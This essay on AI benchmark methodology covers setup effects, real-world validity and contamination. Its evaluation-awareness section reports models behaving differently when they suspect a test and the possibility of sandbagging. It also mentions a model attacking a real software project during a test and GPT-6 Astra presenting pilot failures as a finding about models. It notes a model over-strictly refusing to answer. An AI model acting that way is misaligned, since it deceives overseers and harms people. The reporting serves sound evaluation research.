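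Forecasting tests use questions that nobody can answer yet. ForecastBench, from the Forecasting Research Institute, scores models' probability estimates for future events once the outcomes are known. Because the answers don't exist when the models are tested, the models can't have memorised them and the answer key can't already be out of date.

If a forecasting question takes six months to resolve, the company may have replaced the model before the score arrives. In *Programming Prescience*, Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026) interviewed 15 prize-winning builders of forecasting systems and found that evaluation was one of the builders' main difficulties. Several tested their systems in tournaments that resolve every two weeks, which gives faster results but leaves out longer-term questions.

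Testing on past events is faster still, but the outcome may be in the model's training data, or the model may find it by searching the web. Builders can avoid the first problem by choosing events that happened after the training data ends, but for a new model this leaves few resolved questions.

### Comparing one edition with the next

A new edition of a benchmark changes the questions, so its scores are on a different scale. Archiving the old edition keeps earlier results interpretable, and *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, promises to archive the old edition whenever a task changes. But an archive alone can't show whether 52% on the new edition is better or worse than 60% on the old one.

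When an edition only loses tasks, evaluators can remove those tasks from earlier results too. Emergence WebVoyager recommends this for broken tasks, and it requires no new runs if results were published task by task. When an edition gains or changes tasks, evaluators can run the same models on the old and new editions. Buchanan and colleagues did this with 19 agents after repairing Terminal-Bench. The ranking barely changed, with a correlation of 0.958, but individual scores moved by up to 12 points and some agents moved three places. An agent with 50% on the old edition typically scored about 54% on the new one, while the two weakest agents scored lower than before.

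Running 19 models on a second edition of the invented benchmark would cost $76,000, and some of the models might no longer be available. Including some of the same tasks in both editions is a cheaper way to compare scores across them. Suppose 50 of the 200 tasks appear in both, and among models with equal results on those 50, those tested on the new edition score 6 points lower overall. The new edition is then about 6 points harder.

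Now suppose a model scored 60% on the old edition and scores 52% on the new one:

- apparent change: 52 − 60 = −8 points
- score on the old scale: 52 + 6 = 58%
- change after the correction: 58 − 60 = −2 points

The remaining 2 points are less than the standard error of either score (about 3.5 points), so they are not evidence that the model got worse. The correction can also reverse a comparison. A newer model's 55% on the new edition is lower than the old model's 60%, but it is equivalent to about 61% on the old scale.

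The link between editions depends on the shared tasks staying the same, but models have had the most time to learn from leaked answers to those tasks. If newer models do better on them for that reason, the new edition will look harder than it is, and the correction will be too large.

A fixed correction of 6 points also can't hold everywhere, because scores flatten near the ceiling. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, handles this by placing models and benchmarks on one scale. It gives each model an ability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, which describes how sharply scores rise with ability:

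**expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))**

This is item response theory applied to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. With a slope of 1, a new edition that lowers a 60% score to 54% is about 0.25 units harder. The same increase in difficulty would lower a 95% score only to about 94%.

Epoch AI estimates models' abilities and benchmarks' difficulties together from many results, so no model has to take every test. If one model has taken benchmarks 1 and 2, and another has taken 2 and 3, their results on benchmark 2 connect benchmarks 1 and 3. Evaluators can therefore compare an older model, from before a benchmark saturated, with a newer model that has taken only the replacement benchmark, as long as enough models in between have taken both benchmarks.

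A single ability number can't represent a model that is strong at one kind of work and weak at another. For instance, SWE-2 and GPT-6 Astra rank in opposite orders on the older and newer versions of Terminal-Bench, but on a joint scale with one ability per model, the model with the higher ability should lead on both. The index has to treat such a reversal as error, so it is better suited to tracking general progress than to choosing a model for a particular job. It also assumes that a model's name refers to the same system in every result, so an unannounced update between two tests would distort the link between them.

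## How prompts, tools and computing budgets change a score

The same model can get different scores in different setups. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the benchmark's standard setup. Both scores are accurate, but each applies to the model with a particular prompt, scaffold, set of tools, computing budget, number of attempts and grader.

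### The two ARC-AGI-3 setups

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Its score depends on how many levels it completes and how many actions it takes compared with human players.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the fullest account of the two setups, though it covers GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor. In the standard setup, every company's models get the same minimal interface, and a model carries forward only the reasoning it writes down. The other setup, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarises long conversations. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with this adapter.

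OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why memory matters so much on this benchmark. The official software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and short notes but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens.

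ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in both setups at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard setup | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, standard setup | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
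| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

The adapter gave higher scores for less money at every level. Reasoning effort moved the score by 45 points in the standard setup but by only about 3 with the adapter, so the effects of a configuration's parts don't simply add up.

Readers can easily mix up the two setups. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported the 99.9% score in a sentence that didn't name the setup. An ARC Prize results page lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95% without labelling the setups. That looks like a gain of 92 points, but the gain in the standard setup was 55 points.

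The setup can also change the ranking. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% in the standard setup, almost 9 points above GPT-6.2 Astra. On ARC Prize's results page, presumably with adapters, Fable 5.2 scored 97.72% and GPT-6.2 scored 100%.

### Prompt wording

Early language models were very sensitive to the format of a prompt. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar et al., 2023) varied details such as spacing and separators. The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a small open model, differed by up to 76 points between formats.

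Formatting probably matters less for current models, although the evidence is thin. Messing found that prompt wording hardly mattered on one safety benchmark.

Instructions that change what a model does can change its score. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) changed one instruction so that the agent would stop and report when it ran into difficulty. A script then restarted it with a reminder of the goal. Across four configurations of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose by 1.4 to 7.3 points, while the changes on Terminal-Bench were small and mixed. The agent also used more tokens on ARC-AGI-3, so some of the gain may come from extra computing rather than the new instruction.

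An instruction can also affect some models more than others. AssistantBench, a test of web research, includes an instruction not to guess. Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes followed this so strictly that it gave no answer even after finding the right information, and so missed a point that a less cautious model would have scored.

On the invented benchmark, which can reliably detect only gaps of about 10 points, even the largest effect Rodionov measured could easily go unnoticed.

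### Scaffolds and tools

Companies usually report coding scores from scaffolds that suit their own models. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety instead ran every model in Terminus-2, which lets models act only through terminal commands.

| Model | Developer's reported score | Same scaffold for all |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7% | 50.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4% | 56.7% |
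| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.4% | 37.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.6% | 51.4% |

Claude Opus 4.6 leads GPT-5.4 by 6 points in the common scaffold but trails it by 4 in the developers' figures. The small GPT-5.4 nano gains 15 points and almost matches Opus 4.6. Kapoor and colleagues found a similar pattern on Online Mind2Web, which tests how well models use websites. Claude models did better in the BrowserUse scaffold, and OpenAI's models did better in the SeeAct scaffold.

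Scaffolds built for one benchmark usually beat general ones. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, a short version of the coding test, the specialised scaffold beat the general one in 11 of 12 comparisons using the same models. A specialised scaffold can help without giving the model any new facts. Rodionov's general agent could already read instructions on when to restart a game, but it scored below an agent built for ARC-AGI-3. Moving the restart decision into a script closed 34% to 60% of the gap.

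Tools can raise a score by doing work that a model would otherwise have to do in its own reasoning. ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra with the ability to run code, and the model wrote map readers, route planners and search programs for individual games. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools. Faulty tools lower scores. Kapoor and colleagues found that agents on three benchmarks had met an obstacle, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks.

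A more expensive configuration often scores no better. On Online Mind2Web, Claude Sonnet 4 in BrowserUse cost $1,577 and scored 40%, while GPT-5 in SeeAct cost $171 and scored 42%. On GAIA, the $2,828 run scored 28%, while another agent listed by Hugging Face cost $1,686 and scored 57.6%. The runs in each pair differ in more than the scaffold, so these comparisons can't show how much of the extra cost the scaffold caused.

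Hugging Face also cites Exgentic, a $22,000 comparison of agents that found a 33-fold difference in cost on identical tasks. Hugging Face attributes the difference to the scaffold, but according to Rodionov, Exgentic combined five scaffolds with five models, so model prices may explain part of it. Among the closed models, scores depended more on the model than on the scaffold.

*An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) compared two coding agents on statistical modelling. Their work was of comparable quality, but the median cost per run was $4.19 for Claude Code and $0.60 for Codex.

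### Success and the computing budget

A longer attempt gives a model more chances to search, test its work and recover from mistakes. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured this effect at the UK AI Security Institute. They let models continue far beyond the usual limits and recorded how many tokens each attempt had used when it first succeeded. Plotting the share of successful attempts against tokens gives a curve, and an ordinary benchmark score is one point on that curve.

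| Benchmark | Usual token limit | Extended limit | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

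The small gains on the two software tests are weak evidence of a plateau, because their limits less than doubled. The HealthBench result is stronger evidence, since over 600 times as many tokens barely helped. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the sample had only 12 problems. On those problems, the two oldest models levelled off early, while most newer models were still improving at the limit. Testing with a fixed budget can therefore miss more of a new model's ability than an old one's, and so understate progress.

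A model that runs out of tokens may not do better with more. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that hit a 2.5-million-token limit on about 81% of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. Doubling the limit made almost no difference. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that larger budgets raised success on Cybench for some models, but on a test of defensive security work, runs that used more resources did not reliably do better.

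The budget can also decide which model comes first. Suppose two models take the invented benchmark, and the share of tasks each solves follows a simple curve:

**share solved = c × b/(b + h)**

Here b is the budget per attempt, c is the share of tasks the model would solve with an unlimited budget, and h is the budget at which it solves half of that share. Model A is quick but limited (c = 60%, h = $4), and Model B is slow but stronger (c = 90%, h = $25).

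| Budget per attempt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 33% | 15% |
| $20 | 50% | 40% |
| $80 | 57% | 69% |

At the benchmark's usual budget of $20, model A leads by 10 points, but at $80, model B leads by more than 11. They tie at $38, where both solve 54% of the tasks. A reader who saw only the $20 scores would correctly choose A for cheap repairs but wrongly conclude that A can do more than B.

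Prices can reverse the order too. If B's maker halved its price, $20 would buy what $40 bought before, and B would score 55% to A's 50% although neither model had changed. In *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a test of finding and fixing security flaws, Claude Opus 4.5 trailed cheaper models when each task had a low spending cap, because its tokens cost more, but it could achieve the best results with enough money. Comparing models at equal token counts would have removed the effect of price, which matters to buyers.

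Evaluators can run each model once with an $80 limit, for at most $16,000, and read the results for lower budgets from the logs instead of doing a separate run for each. This works if the limit doesn't affect the pace of the model's spending.

Raising the reasoning effort is another way to spend more, but the results are less predictable. Kapoor and colleagues found that more effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. They tested models from 2025, and the high setting gave Anthropic's models only 4,096 tokens for reasoning. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests agents as office colleagues, going from low to maximum effort raised the pass rate by 26.3 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 13.5 points for GPT-6.2 Astra. For Claude Fable 5.2, the same change raised the cost per run from $1.05 to $7.54 without a clear gain in the pass rate.

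A higher average score can hide losses on individual tasks. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) found that agents at higher effort solved more tasks overall but failed some that they solved at lower effort. Some of these reversals may be chance variation between attempts.

### Attempts, feedback and grading

Evaluators also choose how many answers a model may submit and whether to tell it if each one is correct. McFadyen and colleagues let models keep submitting and counted a task as solved if any answer was correct. This raised scores by 6 points on FrontierMath and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with counting only the first submission. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct and 9 when it wasn't. Programmers often have tests that give such feedback, but people asking open research questions usually have nothing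 similar.

The same total computing budget can also go to one long attempt or several short ones. With ten separate attempts, the chance of at least one success on Humanity's Last Exam was 61%, compared with 42% for a single long attempt. On FrontierMath, splitting the budget raised the chance only from 63% to 65%, and three of the newest models did worse. The figures for separate attempts assume that someone can recognise the correct answer among the ten.

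The choice of grader mattered far more than prompt wording on Messing's safety benchmark. Scores also depend on which answer is graded. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission of models that had received no feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse.

### One standard setup or the best for each model

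ARC Prize defends its standard setup as a way to compare all models through the same interface, and believes a future general AI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. A standard setup also limits how much a company can raise its score through engineering around the model.

Such engineering can help a model score highly. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an ARC-AGI-3 entry that ran a compressed open model on a single graphics card for nine hours. It scored 75.56% on a public competition leaderboard, which used different games from ARC Prize's verified tests. The agents kept files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts, and Frieder credits the result to many such choices together. The score alone does not show how much the model contributed.

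OpenAI argues for testing models with the settings its own products use. It trains its models to build on their earlier reasoning, and ChatGPT and Codex preserve that reasoning. Deleting it after every move therefore tests the model under conditions few users would encounter.

A shared interface may also suit some models better than others. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had used an older OpenAI-style interface that lacked newer features. ARC Prize replied that it avoids provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

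OpenAI has the better argument about whether GPT-6.2 Astra can play these games. The adapter changes how the model remembers its work, and for GPT-6 Astra it also cost less than the standard setup. The standard score is still useful for measuring how well a model does with only its own notes.

A standard setup with equal budgets is usually better for research on progress between models. A safety team needs the strongest setup it can build. A company choosing a coding assistant should test the products it could buy, with the budget it plans to spend.

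Best-effort testing has no natural stopping point, and it becomes unfair when one model gets more effort than another. If a developer spends six months tuning its own scaffold and a day tuning a rival's, the comparison partly measures the difference in tuning effort. Evaluators could give each model the same elicitation budget. On the invented benchmark, $20,000 per model would pay for five full passes with different prompts and scaffolds, preferably on practice tasks that don't count towards the final score.

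ARC Prize now plans to report both setups with clear labels. Running a second setup roughly doubles the cost of testing a model, which seems worth it at least for models with scores near the top.

### What a report has to disclose

*CT0* (2026), a report on a cybersecurity model, argues that a Cybench score without a stated budget measures the budget as much as the model. Its developers fixed their budget and prompts before testing, which also kept them from adjusting the conditions after seeing the results. To let others repeat a result, evaluators need to publish at least:

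- **Model:** the dated version, the company hosting it, the reasoning effort and the temperature. Kapoor and colleagues found that some hosts served versions with different numerical precision under the same name.
- **Prompts:** the full text, including any instructions that the scaffold adds.
- **Scaffold and tools:** the software version, internet access, and what the model keeps between steps and when its context fills up.
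- **Limits:** tokens, money, time and turns per attempt, and how many attempts reached a limit.
- **Attempts:** how many the model made, what feedback it received and which answer counted.
- **Grading:** the checks or the grading model, with its version and instructions.
- **Tasks and machines:** the benchmark version, any tasks left out, and the processors and memory available.

CAIS published much of its test setup for SWE-bench Pro, including the 8 processors, 16 gigabytes of memory and 100-minute limit for each task. It also blocked access to GitHub and hid each project's history so that models couldn't look up the original fix. When CAIS ran GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, the model scored 54.7%, still 3 points below the 57.7% that OpenAI reported. The difference could be due to chance, hardware, the blocked access or a setting that only OpenAI knows.

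## Why test performance can differ from performance in use

A company can run a model with the same settings used to obtain its published score and still find it less useful at work than expected from that score. External validity, the degree to which a score holds outside the test, depends on how closely the work resembles the test. Benchmarks leave out much of what makes work difficult.

Each task in the invented benchmark includes a clear description of the fault, but a real customer who reports a fault may have only a vague idea of what is wrong. The engineer needs local knowledge, such as which odd behaviour other teams depend on, and has to get colleagues to approve the change. A clumsy repair can pass an automatic check and still cause trouble a year later. Most teams also have standards that no grader checks, such as keeping code easy to read.

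Tasks taken from real jobs can still leave out most of what those jobs involve. On Epoch AI's podcast, Burnham said that GDPval, OpenAI's set of office tasks, supplies the documents a model needs and asks for one finished document. He takes a high score as evidence that AI can do self-contained assignments in many occupations, but thinks it would have been foolish to expect the test to predict the automation of whole jobs.

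*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) sorts evaluation methods by the questions they can answer. A benchmark can measure how often a system gives an accurate answer, but to learn whether an AI assistant improves people's work, researchers have to study the people using it.

### Patches that pass the tests but fail review

Software allows an unusually direct comparison because an automatic grader and the program's maintainers can judge the same patch. METR (2026) asked four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written patches and decide whether they would accept each one. The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5.

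Reviewers don't always agree about what good code is, so METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had originally accepted, without telling the maintainers which were which. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which would adjust a rate of 34% to 50%.

After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was on average 24 points below the automated score. Without it, the gap was 35 points. These gaps imply that about 58% of attempts passed the automated tests, while maintainers would have accepted about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. If the adjusted proportion held in the invented benchmark, a model that passes 100 tasks would have produced about 58 acceptable repairs.

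The 68% is based on 47 patches, so it has a standard error of about 7 points, which METR's error bars don't include. The gap would be about 16 points if the true figure were 55%, and about 30 if it were 81%. We can therefore be much more confident that there is a gap than about how large it is. The gap also varied between projects, from 18 to 43 points.

Maintainers rejected some patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the reported fault, even though they had passed the tests.

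METR measured how often maintainers accepted the models' first drafts, and does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. A human developer would normally get comments and revise the patch, but the models had one attempt. Better instructions might have prevented many of the rejections. However, METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made the review more lenient.

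The changes were also small, averaging about 17 lines in the human versions. An earlier check by METR (2025) used 18 harder tasks, where the human patches averaged over 500 lines, and also suggested that automatic scoring overstates real-world performance. Models have improved a lot since both studies, so neither shows how large the gap is today.

### Whether AI makes developers faster

In early 2025, the best models could complete 40% to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified on their own. But in a trial METR ran at about that time, AI made experienced developers slower. Sixteen open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers had expected it to save them time.

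METR (2026) began a larger trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial.

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals in the second trial include zero. METR also considers the estimates unreliable because some developers refused to take part rather than do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common.

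Suppose developers held back a fifth of their tasks from the trial, and AI would have halved the time on those but saved only 4% on the rest. If all the tasks took equally long without AI, the true saving would be about 13%, roughly three times what the trial would find. A reanalysis gives some support to this explanation. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6% speed-up over the whole sample and 12% on the tasks where developers had expected AI to save substantial time.

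METR thinks AI was probably helping developers more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the increase. The trial measured the time people spent on tasks they were willing to submit. Even that time became hard to record, because some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids the problem by giving everyone AI and the same task. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a program that fine-tunes a model run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which made them 1.8 times as fast.

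That figure compares a newer model with an older one, so it can't show how much either helps compared with working without AI. It also comes from a single task with a clear goal and a numerical measure of success. The pilot solves the recruitment problem but is less realistic than the earlier trials, in which developers brought their own work. Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5 with newer versions.

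### Chatbots and medical decisions

A model can also do well when tested alone but badly in conversation with the people it is meant to help. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 1,298 members of the public. Participants read descriptions of medical situations from a set of ten, named conditions that might explain them and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group could use any other source.

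In one study of medical advice, models working alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group. Some users left out details the model needed, and others didn't adopt its correct suggestions. Neither standard medical questions nor conversations with simulated patients had predicted these failures.

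The trial measured how people responded to written cases about someone else. Real patients know more about their own symptoms and have more at stake, but they may be frightened or in pain, so they could do better or worse than the participants. All three models date from 2024, and companies have since released much stronger ones. Newer models may be better at drawing out missing details, but medical exam scores can't show whether they are.

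### When a model recognises a test

Some models can detect that they are probably being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If a model behaves differently when it detects signs of a test, its results may not reflect its behaviour in use. Most of the evidence comes from safety evaluations, which examine what a model tends to do, but a model that deliberately held back would also get a misleadingly low capability score.

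Models now often suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report that accompanied the model, gave a rate of about 13% in one set of tests, but the tests differ too much to compare the two figures directly. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra also describes more signs of evaluation awareness.

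A model may say that a scenario looks artificial and still do what it would have done anyway. It may also recognise a test without saying so. The rate of voiced suspicion can therefore underestimate how often the model recognises a test and overestimate how often its suspicion changes its behaviour.

Researchers can learn more by changing what the model believes and comparing its behaviour. When Anthropic suppressed internal signals linked to test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports a different result for Claude Mythos 5, which had attacked a real software project during a test. When the UK institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the attack rate did not fall. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said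 more often that they were being tested, so the improvement may be partly an effect of the test.

If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, evaluations can greatly understate how often it misbehaves in use. Suppose it misbehaves in 1% of cases when it suspects a test and in 5% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of evaluation cases but only 10% of real ones, evaluators will measure a rate of about 1.2%, while the rate in use will be 4.6%. Evaluators could count only the cases without suspicion, but 1,000 attempts would include about 40 of those and perhaps two failures, too few for a precise estimate. If the model behaved the same either way, its suspicion would not distort the measurement.

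### What correlated scores can predict

Defenders of benchmarks reply that scores on different tests tend to rise together, and that models have become more useful as their scores have risen. Burnham recalls that around 2019 it was unclear whether benchmarks correlated with anything. Coding agents now help with many tasks that don't resemble the published tests, although he adds that AI companies may be training on far more kinds of task than outsiders can see.

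Adamczewski is less confident. In 2020, he would have expected AI that could answer questions like those in GPQA to have much larger effects on the economy than he saw when models scored around 50%. Burnham replies that the huge investment in AI and the industry's growing revenue are large effects. On this evidence, benchmarks seem to have correctly indicated that AI was becoming important, but to have been a poor guide to how quickly people would benefit.

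Benchmark scores can correlate highly with performance in use and still overstate it, because correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise together, whatever their levels. Suppose five models score 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% on a benchmark, and can do 8%, 10%, 12%, 14% and 16% of the work in some job. The correlation is perfect, but each model's score is five times the share of the work it can do.

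METR's maintainer review provides a real example. METR converted the results into time horizons, the length of task that a model completes half the time:

| Model | Time horizon by automated tests | Time horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
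| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The two sets of time horizons have a correlation of about 0.6, but the automated ones are between 2 and 20 times as long. GPT-5 ranks second by the automated tests but ties for last by the maintainers' decisions. METR found its code quality substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models. METR warns that these estimates are unstable because the tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, so the exact ratios deserve little weight.

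Models can also rank differently in one field than on a general index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the Epoch Capabilities Index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on a version for software engineering alone.

Figures from inside AI companies suggest that the difference in level persists with newer models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), OpenAI found that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated that at a success rate of 80%, task lengths based on benchmarks were 33 times those measured inside OpenAI and 41 times those measured inside Google. These multiples are rough because he converted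 his benchmark figures from Epoch AI's index, but the conversion would have to be off by a factor of 33 to explain all of even the smaller difference.

### Field trials, observation and realistic tasks

In a field trial, people use a system for their own work, and researchers compare the results with those of a control group. This gives the most direct evidence of whether the system helps, but it is expensive. If the 800 tasks in METR's second trial took two hours each, the developers' pay came to about $80,000 and would have been $240,000 at the original rate. The confidence interval for new developers was still 24 points wide.

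The invented benchmark costs a similar amount to build, but its owners can test the next model for $4,000, while a field trial has to start again for each model. METR's second trial took about half a year, and newer models were available by the time it ended. Control groups are also becoming harder to recruit because fewer people want to work without AI. METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay.

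Researchers who observe ordinary use don't have to ask anyone to give up AI. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) analysed 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, from 718 companies. The companies adopted AI at different times, so they could compare changes at those that had just adopted it with changes at the others over the same period.

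Both coding assistants and agents raised coding productivity, but software output rose less. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) also reports that developers with AI write much more code, but their releases of new software don't increase as much. With agents, code review became a bottleneck because reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. A benchmark that tests only the writing of code would miss this bottleneck.

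Observation costs little per data point because the records already exist, but they usually belong to private companies. Chen and Stratton needed the cooperation of a firm that sells engineering analytics. Companies also choose when to adopt AI, so a reorganisation or another change at the same time could explain part of the effect.

Smaller observational studies are cheaper but harder to interpret. METR (2026) used the records of seven technical staff using Claude Code to estimate that AI reduced the time they needed by a factor of 1.5 to 13 on the tasks where they used it. This is a soft upper bound on the real benefit, because people may use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data. Building the dashboard by hand would have taken much longer, but it may be worth much less than the time saved.

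To try to avoid this problem, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI. Surveys are among the cheapest methods, but the developers in METR's first trial misjudged how AI affected their own speed, and value is probably even harder to estimate.

Evaluators can also make tests more realistic, as Epoch AI did by using tasks from its own work. The October 2026 round had 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models met 65% of the criteria on average, but that every piece of work would have needed revision or been rejected. GPT-6 Astra, for example, gave the models in a pilot experiment so few tokens that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

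One test result carried over directly into use. Claude Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable basic chart on its first try, so Epoch removed that task from the evaluation and now partly automates it in its daily work.

METR's latest tests of skills used in AI research now also include work that requires judgement (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). In one task, models had to design a new AI evaluation. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America, although the best models had improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year.

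Expert grading makes up much of the cost of such tests. If engineers earning $100 an hour spent an hour reviewing each of the 100 repairs that pass the invented benchmark's checks, the review would cost $10,000 per model, two and a half times as much as the attempts. Evaluators can therefore afford only a few tasks, and with 11, as in Epoch's test, a small lead is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

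A company choosing a coding assistant would probably get the best value from a small test on its own work. It could run a model on 50 recently fixed bugs from its private code for $1,000 and pay engineers $5,000 to review the model's fixes. The standard error would be about 7 points, but the score would apply to the company's own programs and standards. To find problems that take months to appear, the company would have to keep records after adopting the assistant.

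## How test questions and answers reach the model

A company that tests models on recent bugs from its private code can be fairly sure that the fixes have never reached the models. Contamination of a public benchmark can raise a model's score without making the model any better at the work.

### Routes with and without intent

Suppose the designers of the invented benchmark post their 200 tasks and reference repairs online. Developers train language models on large collections of web pages, and the next collection will probably include the files. A careful developer can remove them, but people also discuss test questions in blog posts, teaching materials and solution write-ups, which are harder to find. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists these accidental routes and a deliberate one, in which developers add test questions to the training data to raise the model's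 score.

Some answers were available before the test was made. The models that recalled fixes from SWE-bench could have learned them from the original software projects, so hiding the benchmark's files would not have prevented this. Benchmarks based on old exams or published articles have the same weakness.

Test questions can also reach a model in reworded form. Developers often train models on text from other models, and a model that has seen a test may reword the test's questions when asked for practice problems. According to *BAITBENCH* (2026), earlier studies found that reworded questions get past filters that look for matching text, and that datasets derived from a benchmark can leak it without an exact match.

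Developers who train a model on near-copies of a benchmark's tasks usually do so deliberately. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) calls this targeting "benchmaxxing" and reserves "benchleaking" for cases where the test's own examples enter the training data. The distinction matters more for judging the developer's conduct than for judging the score, because a practice task that differs from the original only in its variable names could help the model nearly as much as the original.

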